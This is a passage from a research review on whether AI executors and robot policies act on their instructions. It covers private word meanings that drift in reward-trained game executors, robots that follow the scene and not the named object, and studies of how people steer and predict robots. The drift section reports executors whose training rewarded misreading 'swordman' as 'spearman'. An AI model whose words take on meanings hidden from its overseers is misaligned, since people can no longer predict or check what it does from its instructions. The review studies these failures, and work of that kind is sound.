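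The longer training runs are more convincing. In them, the multitask executor led the single-game executor by 3.7 points when each had its own instructor, and by 8 points when both followed the human-meaning instructor. We would expect this wider gap if longer training on a single game had given some words private meanings. Most words must have remained usable, though, because even the single-game executor had a far higher win rate with human-meaning orders than the original pair's 30.3%.

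Jacob and colleagues also compared orders directly with the executors' actions. They gave the executors randomly chosen orders and kept the cases where the order named a unit to create and the executor trained a unit. For each unit named, they calculated how often the executor trained each type. The probabilities of training the wrong type, added across the named units, came to 2.98 for the executor trained on the ordinary game and 1.98 for the multitask executor.

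Each named type can contribute at most 1 to these totals. If the totals cover all seven types in the game, the average chance of getting the wrong unit was about 43% for one executor and 28% for the other. Some of this may not be drift, because the executor may have been unable to build some units when a random order arrived. There is also no matching total for the executor before it trained on wins and losses. Still, a person who read "train a swordman" and expected a swordman would often have been wrong with either executor.

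Some words drifted further in meaning than others. Jacob and colleagues noticed that the executor's reading of "swordman" had moved towards "spearman". They suggest this happened because spearmen are slightly stronger overall, so an executor that accidentally misread "swordman" as "spearman" would win slightly more often, and training would reinforce the mistake.

### Robots that follow the scene

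Drift requires training on rewards, but an executor that has only imitated recordings can also ignore its instructions if the scene alone reveals the task. CAST's added endings address this problem. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four recent robot policies in familiar scenes with several objects within reach, changing only which object the instruction named. Two of the policies, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, are world-action models, which learn to predict future images as well as actions. The table shows which object the robot went for.

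| Policy | Where | Newly named object | Object from the original instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | Simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | Simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

In these simulated trials, a person who relied on the instruction would have correctly predicted which object the robot would use at most 13% of the time, compared with at least 86.5% for a person who ignored the instruction and relied on their memory of the training recordings. The robots were able to finish the job, but they usually did it with the wrong object.

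Jiang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the policies' internal activity, and it could identify the newly named object with high accuracy, so the policies had registered the words. Yet the words influenced the choice of action much less than the images did, and the part of the network that processed the object's name sometimes stayed focused on the original object.

As with translated instructions, the effect of the words depended on the scene. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence, FastWAM still completed the original task 87.0% of the time on LIBERO-Object, where each task has its own arrangement of groceries. On LIBERO-Goal, where the tasks share one scene, it did so only 4.8% of the time. An entry can therefore help a person predict what the robot will do in a scene where it has practised many tasks, but not in one where it has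 practised a single task.

Earlier tests had found similar behaviour. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a policy given a meaningless string such as "xxx" still picked up the salad dressing and moved it towards the basket, almost exactly as in training. When the researchers removed the bottle, the arm still closed on the spot where the bottle usually stood. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) describes a subtler failure, in which a policy responds to the words and tracks the objects but still selects a familiar behaviour that does not suit the new task.

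To measure whether a robot follows instructions, *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) introduces a set of alternative tasks in familiar scenes and records separately whether the gripper touches the named object and whether the robot completes the task. A success rate alone would count a robot that reaches for the right bottle but drops it and one that puts away the wrong bottle simply as failures, although the first has trouble gripping and the second has trouble following instructions.

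Checking only the final arrangement can mislead in the other direction. *Same Goal, Different Words* (2026) tests whether world-action models treat equivalent descriptions of a position alike, and warns that moving the wrong object can also produce the requested arrangement. For example, a robot told to put the cup to the left of the plate could push the plate to the right instead. The robot could also undo the arrangement if it keeps moving.

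### People who steer and people who predict

People can steer some current robots well with short commands. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026), a person took the place of the instructor, watched the robot and changed its command when necessary. The person had to wait at least two seconds between changes, so they could not control every movement. When the person could choose freely among several styles of command, some of which involved clicking points in the camera image, the robot's performance on the test tasks came close to its maximum. Even with only one style, the person got better results than with ordinary task descriptions.

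This is good evidence that the policy responds to its commands, but steering is easier than predicting. If "move left" sends the arm right, a person watching will notice and try something else. They could even learn to use a command whose words are wrong, if its effect is always the same. The researchers also describe this user as an "oracle" who demonstrates what is achievable, so a newcomer might do worse.

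*SkillComposer* (2026) did involve newcomers, who used ordinary language to program a robot to rearrange objects on a table, prepare a meal and feed someone. In sessions of about 75 minutes, each participant tried a system that learns reusable skills and a plain code-writing model with the same interface, in no fixed order. They rated both on several scales, including how predictable the output was and how well the robot's skills fitted the task. The predictability rating measures how predictable a system feels, and a person can feel confident and still be wrong, as anyone would be who trusted the changed instructions in the tests by Jiang and colleagues. The skill-learning system also tested its programs before using them, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the skills or their names.

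*How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) reports that when people had to judge whether a robot would succeed, some preferred real data about past performance and others preferred estimates, while many used both. Participants also asked for facts about the robot itself, such as its strength, its speed and whether it can tell colours apart. An inventory could easily include some of this information. If the entry for LISA's code 4 had read "turn faucet left, success rate 0%", readers would have known not to use that code in a plan.

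*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) provides the closest model for a prediction test. Participants followed two agents, a medic and an engineer, through a simulated rescue in a damaged building. After a tutorial, they read explanations of the agents' behaviour and answered multiple-choice questions, including one about what the agent would do next according to the explanation.

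To adapt this to an inventory, researchers would replace the explanation with a single entry. They would also need to score the answers against what the agent then did, because a reader can understand a text correctly and still predict wrongly if the text is wrong about the agent. In the rescue study, the researchers summarized each agent's behaviour as a decision tree, a set of branching rules. For one of the engineer's behaviours, the tree matched the agent's actions only 83% of the time, so even someone who followed the rules perfectly would have mispredicted about one move in six.
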